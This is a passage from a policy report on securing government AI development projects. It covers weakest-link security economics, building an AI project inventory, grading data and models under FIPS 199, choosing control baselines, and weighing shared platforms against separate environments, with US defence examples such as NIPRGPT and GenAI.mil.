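Reused keys and trusted links also raise the risk to individual environments. Suppose an intruder who gets into the weak environment has a one-in-ten chance of using a stolen key to enter a particular strong one. The strong environment's yearly risk then rises from 1% to about 3%, even if the two projects share no data. If the ministry fixes the weak environment, some of the attackers it shuts out will try the other nine, so the overall risk would probably be somewhat higher than 9.6%.

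If projects share nothing, the formula does not measure the risk to any one of them. Entering their ten risks would give the chance of a leak somewhere in the ministry, but a bad password on the flood project would not make project C less safe. The formula also overstates the risk if the weak environment holds only a masked extract of the records. For tampering, it applies only where an altered copy can reach the other users.

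### Why projects spend too little on security

If someone steals claimants' records through the university's server, the flood researchers lose very little, but the agency faces an inquiry and the claimants face fraud. A team that weighs the cost of better protection only against its own likely losses will ignore most of the harm.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared different ways in which separate efforts combine to provide a shared good such as protection. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the person who does least provides, while under a best-shot rule only the greatest effort counts. He found that people neglect a shared good less under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, because they can't rely on others to make up for doing nothing. They neglect it more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989),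 in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran experiments in which people contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed these predictions.

The economist Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems. In the model that Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, sets out, party i gains vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. With two parties under a weakest-link rule, the expected payoff is

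P(min(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P is now the probability that the system holds. Nobody gains by doing more than the least willing party, because the extra effort changes nothing. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the level for everyone, assuming they settle on the best of several possible outcomes. If the parties are identical, Varian finds no underinvestment at all. The trouble comes from differences between them, and the ministry's projects differ a great deal.

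In a simple example, three projects each value a leak-free year at 1, and if all put in effort x, their chance of having one is 1 − e⁻ˣ. Each unit of effort costs two of them 0.1 and the third, a small team with no security officer, 0.4. The third stops adding effort when e⁻ˣ falls to 0.4, which leaves all three with a 60% chance of a leak-free year. The best effort level for the group depends on the average cost, 0.2, and would give them an 80% chance. The third project would be worse off at that level, but the other two would gain more than it lost, so they would benefit from paying for part of its security.

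*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) explains why even identical projects can remain weakly protected. Suppose a project has a secret that can leak only once, and the leak would cost it £1 million. Fixing the project's own weaknesses costs £150,000 a year and removes a 20% yearly risk of a leak. If its neighbours are secure, the fix saves an expected £200,000 and is worth buying.

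If the project has nine unprotected neighbours, each with a 10% chance of causing the same leak through a shared connection, the chance that none of them does so is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The fix is useful only in years when none of them causes the leak. Its value therefore drops to about £77,000, so the project reasonably decides not to buy it, and the other nine decide the same. Kunreuther and Heal found that, over a wide range of costs and risks, identical parties have two stable outcomes, in which either all of them invest or none does. In some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected parties grows.

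When some projects invest in protection, the rest can sometimes have enough reason to invest too. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, worked out the conditions for this when the parties differ. In the example above, the ministry would need to make seven of the ten projects buy the fix. Each of the other three would then have only two unprotected neighbours, which would make the fix worth £162,000 to each of them, so they would buy it without being told.

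### Whether orders and budgets solve the problem

These models assume that each party chooses its own level of protection and pays for it, but government projects often do neither. For example, a minister can order every project to use a second login factor, and the finance ministry can pay for it.

Varian's results support this approach. In the weakest-link case, making whoever causes a failure pay for everyone's losses doesn't generally produce the right amount of effort. A fixed standard of care does, if only those who fall below it are liable. A security baseline is similar, although public officials seldom pay damages for missing one.

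In a March 2026 notice, the US Information Security Oversight Office told agencies that their staff may not enter classified or controlled information into AI systems connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments that don't meet the standards for such information (ISOO, 2026). Under this rule, a project team can't choose to accept the risk in order to meet a deadline.

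Funding is less certain. ISOO also reminded agencies that they must budget for the remaining cost of developing their own policies on controlled information. That money would cover writing rules and moving to the new programme, but it wouldn't pay for a security officer for project A. A presidential order established the programme in 2010 and its policies are still unfinished, which shows how slowly an order can take effect.

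Someone also has to check that an order is followed. At several of the sites that the defence auditors visited, staff weren't following rules on passwords and access that were already in force. A project leader who gets a new rule but no new staff still has an incentive to put deadlines ahead of security, because superiors notice a missed deadline sooner than an unlocked screen. Universities and contractors are also outside the chain of command, so an agency can impose rules on them only through contracts and grants.

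Some pressures in government discourage underspending on security. Officials don't personally keep the money they save, and a scandal in one team can hurt the careers of people in another. The economic models were not built from evidence about government departments. They are most convincing where central control is weak, and there they suggest that a practical remedy is for the projects with the most to lose, or the ministry as a whole, to pay for the weakest project's protection.

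### Attackers with AI

Obscurity used to give a neglected project some protection, because few skilled attackers would spend a week breaking into a flood-mapping server. AI reduces the skilled work such an attack requires. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026).

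Britain's NCSC expects attackers' aims to stay much the same, but judges it highly likely that AI will increase their speed, scale and efficiency (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the danger comes from flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit on a far larger scale. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also reports that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws.

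One attack from February 2026 fits Horne's description closely. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which draws on industry reports, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login factor. The defence auditors had found the same faults at three of their six sites.

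Varian also modelled a contest between one attacker and one defender, which helps explain why AI could widen the gap between projects. Each side compares the cost of effort with the value of winning. If the defender's ratio of cost to value is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender only has to do enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacks continue and the defender has to do everything possible. AI lowers the attacker's costs. It can also lower the defender's by finding flaws and helping to fix them, but only if the team has someone to run the tools and install the fixes. The Marine Corps site in the 2020 audit had no full-time system administrator.

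The British agency predicted in May 2025 that a divide would grow between organisations that keep pace with AI-assisted attackers and those that fall behind. In the ten-environment example, if AI doubled the risk in the weak environment to 40%, the chance of a leak would rise from 27% to 45%, even with the other nine still at 1%.

Official advice on fixing security flaws has become more urgent. On 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. A project that relies on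 a weekly scan, as one defence contractor reportedly did in 2020, could miss that deadline by several days before anyone there knew about the flaw.

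## Listing the projects and setting a security level for each

A ministry can't strengthen its weakest AI project if it doesn't know the project exists or how much protection it needs. The ministry has to decide what counts as an AI project, list the projects and the environments they use, and name an owner for each. The owner then grades the project's data, model and outputs, sets a security level, and chooses and adjusts the controls for that level. Finally, the owner records which events will require a new grade. The 2020 US defence audit also examined how the department managed its AI projects as a whole, and the auditors found problems in the earliest of these steps.

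### Deciding what counts as an AI project

Congress told the US Secretary of Defense to set a standard definition of AI by August 2019. The department still had none in March 2020, so DoD OIG asked the organisations it visited for their own. The Army defined AI as an automated system that learns on its own and performs multiple tasks using machine learning. Project B's model might not count under that definition because it has only one task, finding payment errors. The Strategic Capabilities Office defined AI as "the rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decision making", which is broad enough that it would cover an analyst using a search engine.

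People in the same organisation disagreed about whether a project counted as AI. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager listed a missile project as AI, but the project's own manager said its missiles only flew predefined formations. A contractor for the Office of Naval Research listed an unmanned vehicle as AI, but the office's AI lead called it an autonomy project that used AI to identify images from sensors. He may have been right, but the images and the model that identifies them need protection either way.

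RAND concluded in 2019 that a definition of AI would not help the department identify its AI investments, because the technology changes too quickly. The department's Chief Information Officer cited RAND when he only partly accepted the auditors' call for a definition. He also said a steering group had already agreed to use the definition in the department's 2018 AI strategy. The auditors replied that nobody had told the rest of the department about this decision.

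RAND's argument is reasonable if the aim is to measure spending or forecast staff needs. A security inventory has the simpler aim of finding the places that need protection, so the ministry can ask factual questions: whether a team trains, fine-tunes or tests a model, and whether it holds data collected for that purpose or a copy of a model's weights. A project should be listed if any of the answers is yes. The unmanned vehicle would qualify, and including a doubtful case adds little more than a line to the list.

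An executive order of 29 September 2026 told American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term includes everything in the existing legal definition of AI, and that older contracts and regulations keep their wording. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new legal definition. Anyone who searches contracts for AI projects should therefore use both terms and record which definition the inventory follows.

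### Making the list and naming an owner

The auditors asked 23 defence organisations to list their AI projects, and the answers showed that the list from the department's cost-assessment office included some projects that had ended. A security officer should keep a finished project on the list until someone confirms where the copies of its data and weights went, because they may still be on a server.

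A missing project is more dangerous than an outdated entry, and asking teams to report their own projects will not find every one. Even in 2026, defence officials thought their count of AI cases was too low. By then the Chief Information Officer had added a second source, the annual technology budgets in which the department's organisations have had to report AI investments since August 2019. A ministry can also check research grants, requests for access to large datasets, and cloud bills for rented AI chips. Its finance office will know which university teams it funds, even though those teams may not think of themselves as ministry projects.

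Each entry should name every environment the project uses. Project B's entry would list the agency's cloud, the contractor's labelling system and the university's server. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, a set of guidelines from Ireland's NCSC, recommends a fuller record that covers datasets, models, prompts, software libraries and connections to other systems. This record would also show where each item came from, how it has changed, who owns it and how often someone reviews it. A small public body could begin with datasets, models, environments and owners, then add the rest.

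The list also helps the ministry spot projects with similar needs. The auditors learned that the Marine Corps was building a tool to identify marines at risk of suicide while the Army was analysing data for suicide prevention. They suggested that the two services could save money by working together. The similarity is also a reason to compare security, because both projects would handle very sensitive data about the services' own members and should have similar protection unless someone can explain the difference.

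The owner must know enough to judge the harm and have the authority to stop the work. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency told the auditors that its contracting officers lacked the skills to assess how lost data would affect an organisation, and suggested programme managers or technical representatives instead. The auditors agreed that contracting officers might lack the knowledge, but said their recommendation already told those officers to work with the office that had requested the contract. For project B, the owner should be someone at the benefits agency who understands claimants' records. The contractor and the university can each supply a contact, but neither should decide how much risk the claimants bear.

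### Writing a classification guide

The lead electronics engineer on the Army's project told the auditors that his biggest governance problem was the lack of a security classification guide. Such a guide records in writing which information in a programme needs protection, and at what level. Without one, he found it hard to tell when public information used to develop AI became defence data that needed more protection.

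The problem is harder than it looks, because a team can change what a dataset reveals without adding any secret document to it. A guide for project A might contain these entries:

- A satellite image is public in the form in which its operator publishes it.
- The same image is no longer public once ministry engineers mark a weak point in a flood barrier on it.
- A selection of public images needs protection if the choice of places reveals a concern that the ministry has not announced.
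- A record copied from a ministry system keeps the grade it had there.

DoD OIG listed types of military information that a guide should consider, such as equipment failure rates, locations and supplies of spare parts. A model that predicts when vehicles will break down might need all of these. An enemy could use the same data, which a mechanic could regard as routine, to estimate how many vehicles will be available next month.

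The Chief Information Officer agreed that the department needed comprehensive guidance but wanted its new guide to cover only data that the department's AI centre produced or explicitly modified. The centre would follow other organisations' guides for their data. This makes sense when a project has one source, since the owner usually knows the data best, but it works less well when a team combines five sources whose owners have given similar facts different security levels. The auditors insisted on a common guide as a baseline for the others, pointing out that Congress had asked for guidance on all the department's AI activities.

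### Grading the data, the model and the outputs

Project B's training data contains names and incomes, its weights are a file of numbers, and its output is a score beside a claim. Each can cause a different kind of harm, so each needs its own security level. DoD expects a model's assessment file to include a recommended security level for the model, which goes to the official who authorises the whole system.

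Whether a model should inherit the grade of its training data is disputed. One argument that it should comes from American rules on derivative classification, which require anyone who paraphrases classified information, or generates it in a new form, to mark the result to match the source. Weights trained on secret reports could be such a new form if they retain passages from the reports. Nobody can read a file of weights and list which reports influenced it, as the author of a written summary could do for each sentence, and that uncertainty favours starting with the data's grade.

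A model that automatically inherits the grade of its training data can be graded too high. It might learn only a general pattern, such as how quickly a river rises after rain, from which nobody could recover a single record. If one secret report among a million public ones made a model secret permanently, teams would avoid useful data or ignore the rule. The inherited grade can also be too low. A fraudster with Project B's weights could test invented claims in private, which the claimants' records alone wouldn't allow. The director of the Army's AI task force warned the auditors that attackers could reverse-engineer a model to learn its weaknesses and aspects of the original data.

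A model should by default get the highest confidentiality grade of any data used to train it. The model's team has an interest in a lower grade, so only the owner of that data should be able to lower it, and only after tests that try to extract the data from the model. Anyone involved should be able to propose a higher grade. Combining information can make a model more revealing than any of its sources, and DoD advises cybersecurity staff, data scientists, data owners and classification authorities to discuss this risk.

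Integrity requirements run in the opposite direction, from the model to its training data. How much a model needs protection from tampering depends on what people will use it for, and its training data needs the same level of protection because false data makes the model inaccurate. How available the model needs to be also depends mainly on its use.

A model's outputs can have a different grade from the model itself. A monthly count of payment errors reveals much less than the list of people whose claims the model flagged. NSA's advice to give outputs the same classification as the inputs is a safe default for project C, whose model writes text based on intelligence reports, but it would be excessive for project B's monthly totals.

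### Calculating the level

FIPS 199, the American civilian grading standard, has a notation for recording these decisions. SC stands for security category:

SC = {(confidentiality, x), (integrity, y), (availability, z)}

Each of x, y and z is low, moderate or high. Confidentiality can also be "not applicable" for a type of information that is entirely public, but not for a whole system, because every system has passwords or similar information to protect.

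Project A holds three main types of information:

- SC images = {(confidentiality, not applicable), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}
- SC flood maps = {(confidentiality, not applicable), (integrity, moderate), (availability, moderate)}
- SC passwords and keys = {(confidentiality, low), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

The owner takes the highest value for each aim, which gives

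SC project A = {(confidentiality, low), (integrity, moderate), (availability, moderate)}

For a civilian agency, the highest of these three values sets the overall level, so project A is a moderate system. The table applies the same method to all three projects and includes some changes that might happen later. The values are illustrative.

| Project | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall level |
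|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with public images only | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| A, after adding a list of households that need help to evacuate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| A, once rescue crews rely on it | Moderate | High | High | High |
| B, with ordinary claimants' records | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| B, after adding addresses of claimants hiding from violent partners | High | Moderate | Low | High |
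| C, with intelligence reports | High | High | Moderate | Three separate values |

When the ministry gives project A the list of households, the project's overall level stays at moderate even though it now holds people's addresses and medical needs. Someone who reads only the overall level could easily miss this change. NIST allows owners to relax controls that protect only confidentiality when confidentiality is rated lower than the other objectives. The university might therefore have dropped the rules that keep strangers from seeing screens and printouts, and it would need to restore them before the list arrives. An inventory should record the separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability as well as the overall level.

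Project C falls outside FIPS 199, so its row follows the American rules for national security systems. These rules use the same three aims as FIPS 199 but keep their values separate and set controls for each. DoD applies them to all its systems, even those unrelated to national security. The Navy's disputed platform, with values of moderate, moderate and low, therefore starts with only the low set of availability controls. A civilian agency with the same values would start with the full moderate baseline and have to justify removing anything. Project C also needs the controls that come with its classification, whatever its three values are.

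### Choosing a baseline and adding controls for AI

The security level determines which NIST baseline a civilian American project starts from. These baselines cover computer systems in general, and several organisations have worked out what AI projects should add. DoD has a tailoring guide, and NIST (2026) is drafting overlays, which are ready-made adjustments to a baseline for a particular kind of system. The British government issued a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI based its standard EN 304 223 on it. Ireland's guidelines broadly follow the European standard. MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, published its SAFE-AI framework in 2025.

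| Control set | What it adds for AI | Security levels |
|---|---|---|
| DoD tailoring guide | Tables that match AI threats to existing controls at each stage of a system's life | Uses the defence grades |
| NIST overlays (unfinished) | Advice on applying existing controls to models, training data and pipelines | Assume a moderate system |
| British code and EN 304 223 | Thirteen principles, including dedicated environments for training and tuning | None of their own |
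| Irish guidelines | Questions for managers and technical staff, grouped under seven principles | None of their own |
| MITRE's SAFE-AI | Threats to the environment, platform, model and data, linked to NIST's controls | Relies on NIST's |

NIST's overlays suit American civilian agencies well, but they are late. NIST hoped to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an outline for predictive AI and moved the target for a full draft to between April and June. On 20 October the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed nothing newer than the outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

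The outline is still useful. It works through eleven sample controls, leaving each requirement unchanged but adding explanation and, for vulnerability scanning, suggested settings. For example, an existing control limits people to the access they need for their work. NIST explains that this limit should also apply to services, models and the pipelines that move data between them, and a team can apply it that way now. NIST's longer list of candidate controls includes tracing where components came from, accepting inputs only from trusted sources, and filtering the system's outputs.

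Projects A and B train their own models, so they would also need the planned overlay for AI developers. NIST (2025) has proposed linking its controls to its existing advice on secure AI development, again if resources allow. A project graded high would have to add more controls itself, because NIST assumes a system graded moderate. NIST has asked for comments on whether that assumption is right.

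DoD's guide is complete and deals directly with the environments where teams train models. Its main weakness for a ministry with projects at several levels is that it barely covers how protection should change with classification. DoD also describes it as tailoring guidance and best practice, so an organisation can adjust it.

Ireland's guidelines are probably the easiest place for a small public body to start. One of their questions is whether the development environment is strictly separate from live systems and has equivalent access controls, network segmentation and logging. Project B would fail this test if engineers could copy claimants' records to a loosely controlled server. But the guidelines are advisory, and "apply proportionately" gives a manager little help in deciding how much security is enough. NCSC-IE recommends using the guidelines within CyFun, a general Belgian cybersecurity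 framework that does have graded levels.

These sets overlap a good deal, so a ministry doesn't need to adopt all of them. An American agency could start with NIST's baseline and use DoD's tables to find what it has missed. A European body could start with the Irish questions and use EN 304 223 when it needs requirements that an auditor can check one by one.

### A common minimum

The next table gives one workable minimum for every AI project, with additions at higher levels. It draws on these control sets but doesn't reproduce any official baseline. For instance, NIST's low baseline doesn't require idle sessions to lock, but locking them takes so little effort that every project may as well do it.

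| Area | Every project | Added at moderate | Added at high or for classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Individual accounts, a second login factor, automatic screen locks | Access limited to each person's or program's task, with regular reviews | Vetted staff and stricter control of administrators |
| Data | A known source and owner, backups, limits on who can change it | Encrypted storage, masking where practical, checks for tampering | Isolated storage and separate approval for each copy |
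| Models | A record of versions and locations, limits on who can replace them | Integrity checks before use, alerts for unusual copying | Tighter limits on who can reach the weights |
| Software | Approved libraries, prompt security fixes, full virus scans | Code review and a scan whenever a model is added | Penetration tests and a separate environment for testing changes |
| Monitoring | Activity logs and a named person who reads them | Automatic alerts | Constant monitoring by security staff |

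The owner should apply the additions separately for each aim. In its original form, project A needs the moderate checks for tampering, but it does not need encrypted storage because its images are already public.

Tailoring then adjusts this set of controls to the project. A useful record of each change lists the control, what changed, the reason, who accepted any remaining risk, and when the decision expires. Some decisions also need higher-level approval. In the US defence department, an official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, but must justify the decision in the list of open risks and in a formal exception to policy.

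### Recording what triggers a new grade

At three of the sites in the 2020 audit, staff expected more sensitive data to arrive later, or said that it might. A grade needs a list of events that will reopen it, written before any of them happens. The main ones are:

- The project receives a new type of data, or combines datasets that were previously separate.
- Someone finds that the outputs reveal more than expected.
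- People begin to rely on the model for a more serious purpose.
- Another team adopts the model or copies its data.
- The system gets a new connection, supplier or hosting environment.
- A model that was fixed starts learning from new data while in service.

DoD emphasizes the choice of when a model stops learning because it affects how attackers can reach the model. A flood model that is trained once and then frozen is vulnerable to poisoned images only until training ends. If it retrains every night on pictures from the public, anyone with a phone can try to poison it.

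A written trigger for regrading a project fails if nobody notices the event. For example, an official might email the list of vulnerable households to project A without anyone thinking of it as a change to the system. The ministry should therefore require the sender to check the inventory before releasing data. If project A's confidentiality grade is still low, the sender should hold the list back until the owner has regraded the project and the new controls are working. The annual review can catch cases this check misses.

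### One rule for all, or a rule for each project

The director of the Army's AI task force told the auditors that a single policy for all AI data and models was wrong. The Army's material ranged from fully releasable to highly classified, and he wanted different protection for university partners and for systems in operational use. The auditors agreed that the department needed overarching guidance and said that a classification guide should address his concerns.

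The Defense Threat Reduction Agency had a related worry that a single definition of AI could force contractors to meet every security standard, however small their research project. It proposed a definition with several tiers. The auditors answered that NIST already tells organisations to tailor controls to their work and its risks, so a common definition needn't lead to identical controls.

The auditors were right on this narrow point, because the definition only determines which projects are listed, while the amount of protection each one gets is set by its grade. But tailoring depends on a judgement of the risk. Both sides in the Navy dispute accepted tailoring and still disagreed about a single safeguard.

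There are good arguments for more uniformity. An assessor can check fixed rules quickly and use them to compare projects, and a team under pressure can't justify dropping a mandatory control. Under DoD's guide, each part of the department decides how much risk it will tolerate, within the department's wider rules. Two parts could therefore tailor their controls properly and still protect the same data quite differently, and an attacker would only have to find the one that tolerates more risk.

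Uniform rules also have drawbacks. If a small team like the Army's had to meet every rule meant for secret systems, it would have less time to read logs and install fixes. Researchers who find the official environment unusable may move their work to personal accounts, where it won't appear in any inventory.

The Army's objection is a persuasive argument against identical protection, but not against a short list of minimum requirements for everyone. A university partner can use a second login factor and lock its screens without treating public images as secrets. Above that minimum, data should keep the same grade in every organisation that holds it, though each project can adapt how it meets the grade. Someone outside the project should approve any exception, preferably the owner of the data, who has the most to lose if the project's judgement is wrong.

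## Choosing between shared platforms, separate environments and contractors' systems

Once a project has a security level and a set of controls, someone has to run an environment that meets them. The ministry can put several projects on one shared platform, give a project its own environment, or pay a contractor to do the work on the contractor's machines. Many projects combine these options. For example, Project B trains its model in the agency's rented cloud while a contractor labels the records elsewhere.

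| | Shared platform | Separate environment | Contractor's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | One team covers many projects | Each project needs its own, and small ones often go without | The contractor supplies them, but the agency needs someone to check their work |
| Cost | High to build, low for each extra project | Low to start, but the ministry pays for the same safeguards again and again | Predictable at first, less so once the agency depends on the contractor |
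| Speed | Fast once the platform has approval | Slower, because each environment needs approval | Fast if a suitable contract exists |
| Access to data | Easy to combine datasets, for intruders too | Staff must arrange each transfer | Usually means another copy outside government |
| Fit to the mission | Good for common needs | Good for unusual needs, such as classified work | Good for specialist work |
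| Loss if it fails | Possibly every project | Usually one project | The agency's project, and perhaps other customers' |

Staffing is probably the best reason to share a platform. Ten projects that can each afford half a security officer could pool their money for a team of five, which is enough for someone to read alerts at weekends and install urgent fixes during holidays. The main reason to keep environments separate is to limit the loss when something goes wrong.

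### What ten projects stand to lose

Suppose ten equally valuable projects each have their own environment, with a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. The expected loss is 10 × 0.05, or half a project a year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion.

The ministry then moves all ten projects to one platform. Better staff cut the yearly risk of a breach to 2%, but a breach now exposes all ten projects. The expected loss falls to 0.2 projects a year (10 × 0.02), while the chance of losing all ten rises to 2% a year, or about 18% over ten years.

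Compartments inside the platform, such as separate accounts, networks and encryption keys for each project, reduce this risk. If each breach starts in one project and the compartments contain nine in ten breaches, the expected loss is 0.02 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10), or 0.038 of a project.

| Arrangement | Expected loss a year | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
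| Ten separate environments at 5% | 0.5 projects | 40% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| One platform at 2% | 0.2 projects | 2% | 2% |
| One platform at 2%, with compartments | 0.038 projects | 2% | 0.2% |

The expected loss is calculated as if losing ten projects were ten times as bad as losing one. It could be worse, because ten stolen datasets may reveal more in combination, or ten public services may stop on the same day. With these invented figures, the platform without compartments is still the better choice unless losing all ten projects is more than 25 times as bad as losing one. With compartments, the threshold is about 240 times.

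The 2% figure is the most doubtful, because a platform that holds ten projects attracts more capable attackers than a flood-mapping server does. If the platform's yearly risk rises above 5%, the version without compartments is worse on every measure except the chance of losing at least one project. Compartments also depend on things that all the projects share, such as the login system and the administrators' accounts. An intruder who takes over an account with access to every compartment can reach all the projects without breaching the barriers between them.

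Based on these figures, a shared platform with compartments looks like the better choice for the ministry's project B. Project C stays in its own enclave, and project A can stay at the university if it meets the common minimum, at least until other teams start building on the flood model.

### American defence platforms

The US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) built an early shared development platform. JAIC's web page *Joint Common Foundation (JCF)* describes it as a secure cloud environment where teams could develop and experiment with AI. After a new team registered, someone from the centre contacted them to discuss their project. The aim was to open AI development to the whole department and produce tools that others could reuse, according to GovCIO Media's *Acting JAIC Director*.

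Martell (2024), then head of the merged office, told Congress that the department had merged the centre with three other organisations in February 2022, including the office that ran the Advana data store. There appears to be no public account of what then happened to the platform or its projects. Such reorganisations are common, so a ministry should decide at the start who will take over a platform's data, model weights and accounts if its sponsor is merged or abolished.

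Advana, by contrast, grew too fast. By 2023 it had more than 72,000 users and far more data than anyone had planned for, according to Defense One (2025). Its managers paused development in June 2024 to strengthen the underlying design. They also decided to separate urgent, often classified military work from slower business records, while keeping the two connected. In January 2026 the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) ordered a split into three programmes, including the War Data Platform.

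The evidence on that platform's controls is mixed. DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report* includes an official's confirmation that an outside review of Advana's controls for fiscal year 2025 was adverse. The Department of War announced that the next review, covering November 2025 to June 2026, gave the War Data Platform a clean opinion. That is a real improvement in a short time, but the opinion covers only controls over financial reporting and doesn't settle the inspector general's findings on Advana's non-financial connections.

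A system that sends its data to a better-run platform remains as vulnerable as it was before. The department's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, said it was not feasible to repair and modernise all the old financial systems in two years, so staff are bringing their data into the War Data Platform instead. *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 70 critical systems now send regular feeds to the platform. This is a sensible way to get the accounts audited by 2028, but an intruder can still steal records from an old system or alter them there before the next feed.

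GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, gives defence staff access to commercial AI models. It is mainly for using models, although staff can also build tools on them. The CDAO (2026) calls it the department's official enterprise AI platform. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 1.7 million people had used it by September 2026, and that roughly half a million were using it almost every day. Staff had also created 100,000 agents on it, each of which needs an owner and a limit on what it can access.

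Officials plan to offer the most advanced models on the secret and top secret networks too. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office in charge, said he was worried that the department doesn't have enough computing power. Teams on a shared platform compete for the same chips, so a project can lose access to them even without an attack. The ten-project example doesn't account for this risk.

A shared platform also makes many teams dependent on its suppliers. GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini, and officials planned to add Anthropic's Claude, among others. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the department wanted access for any lawful purpose. The department named the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In August 2026 a federal judge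 ruled the designation illegal. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform at the end of that month, cleared for Impact Level 5. A team that had built its work on Claude would have needed a replacement regardless of who was right in the dispute. It therefore helps if a platform offers more than one model and teams test their work on a second.

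Users of a shared platform also need to know who is responsible for it. The office behind GenAI.mil and the War Data Platform became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, and its redesigned website names only two officials, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Spokespeople wouldn't confirm who was running Maven, the office's flagship military AI system. Staff may have a fuller list, but contractors and Congress may not.

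### Civilian platforms in the United States and France

USAi, run by the General Services Administration (GSA), gives American civilian agencies a choice of AI models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that GSA wrote contract terms limiting how much of users' conversations vendors can see, and that it runs the same tests on competing models over time. A small agency would struggle to do either alone.

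France's digital directorate, DINUM, built a shared service called Albert, which lets public bodies use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A government that hosts such a model itself can keep using it if the developer withdraws it or changes its terms, but its own staff have to secure the servers and replace the model when it becomes outdated.

### Why the Army blocked an Air Force chatbot

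A shared platform saves little work if other organisations don't accept its approval. NIPRGPT was an experimental chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2024 for staff across the US Defense Department. On 17 April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Army Blocks Air Force’s AI Program Over Data Security Concerns*.

The Air Force maintained that NIPRGPT was secure. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) states that the system was authorised at Impact Level 5 and had passed independent assessments, and that a certified team had tested its infrastructure and models by attacking them. Users could enter controlled information but not personal information.

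In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), the Army's Chief Information Officer, Leonel Garciga, said the security "wasn't where we felt comfortable", especially for personal information and sensitive contract data. Gabriel Chiulli, the Army technology chief who made the decision, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a survey had found soldiers using experimental chatbots in ways that put Army data at risk. He thought the instructions on NIPRGPT's home page were confusing and might conflict with the Army's own. He also mentioned the Army's duty to keep records and the chance that the Air Force would stop paying for a free service.

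The Air Force and the Army could both have been right. The Air Force had approved NIPRGPT for work that excluded personal information, and the Army worried that soldiers would enter such information anyway. Chiulli doubted that more guidance would help, because soldiers use any useful website they can reach. Neither man publicly identified a breach or a specific technical flaw, so the episode is weak evidence that NIPRGPT fell short of its own grade. It more strongly suggests that an approval covers a particular use, and that another organisation has to check whether its own use is the same.

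Defence policy encouraged organisations to accept each other's authorisations but didn't require it. A requirement would have forced the Army to accept a risk it had good reason to reject. A better rule would let an organisation refuse only if it gave a written reason naming the data, use or attacker that makes its case different. The platform's owner could then fix the problem, and other users would learn of it.

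Within weeks the Army opened a replacement, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which later became available to the Joint Staff and the combatant commands. The workspace now offers more than 23 approved models, according to DefenseScoop. Replacing the tool also mattered for security, because soldiers who lose a useful tool may turn to a public one.

After GenAI.mil opened, the Air Force decided to close NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025, citing the end of its contract. More than 700,000 people had used the chatbot, and they got three weeks' notice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that the Air Force had supplied no export tool and had not clearly explained what would happen to the stored data. A spokesperson said that a plan was being finalised, but such a plan should be in place before users upload any files.

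### What an agency can inherit from a cloud provider

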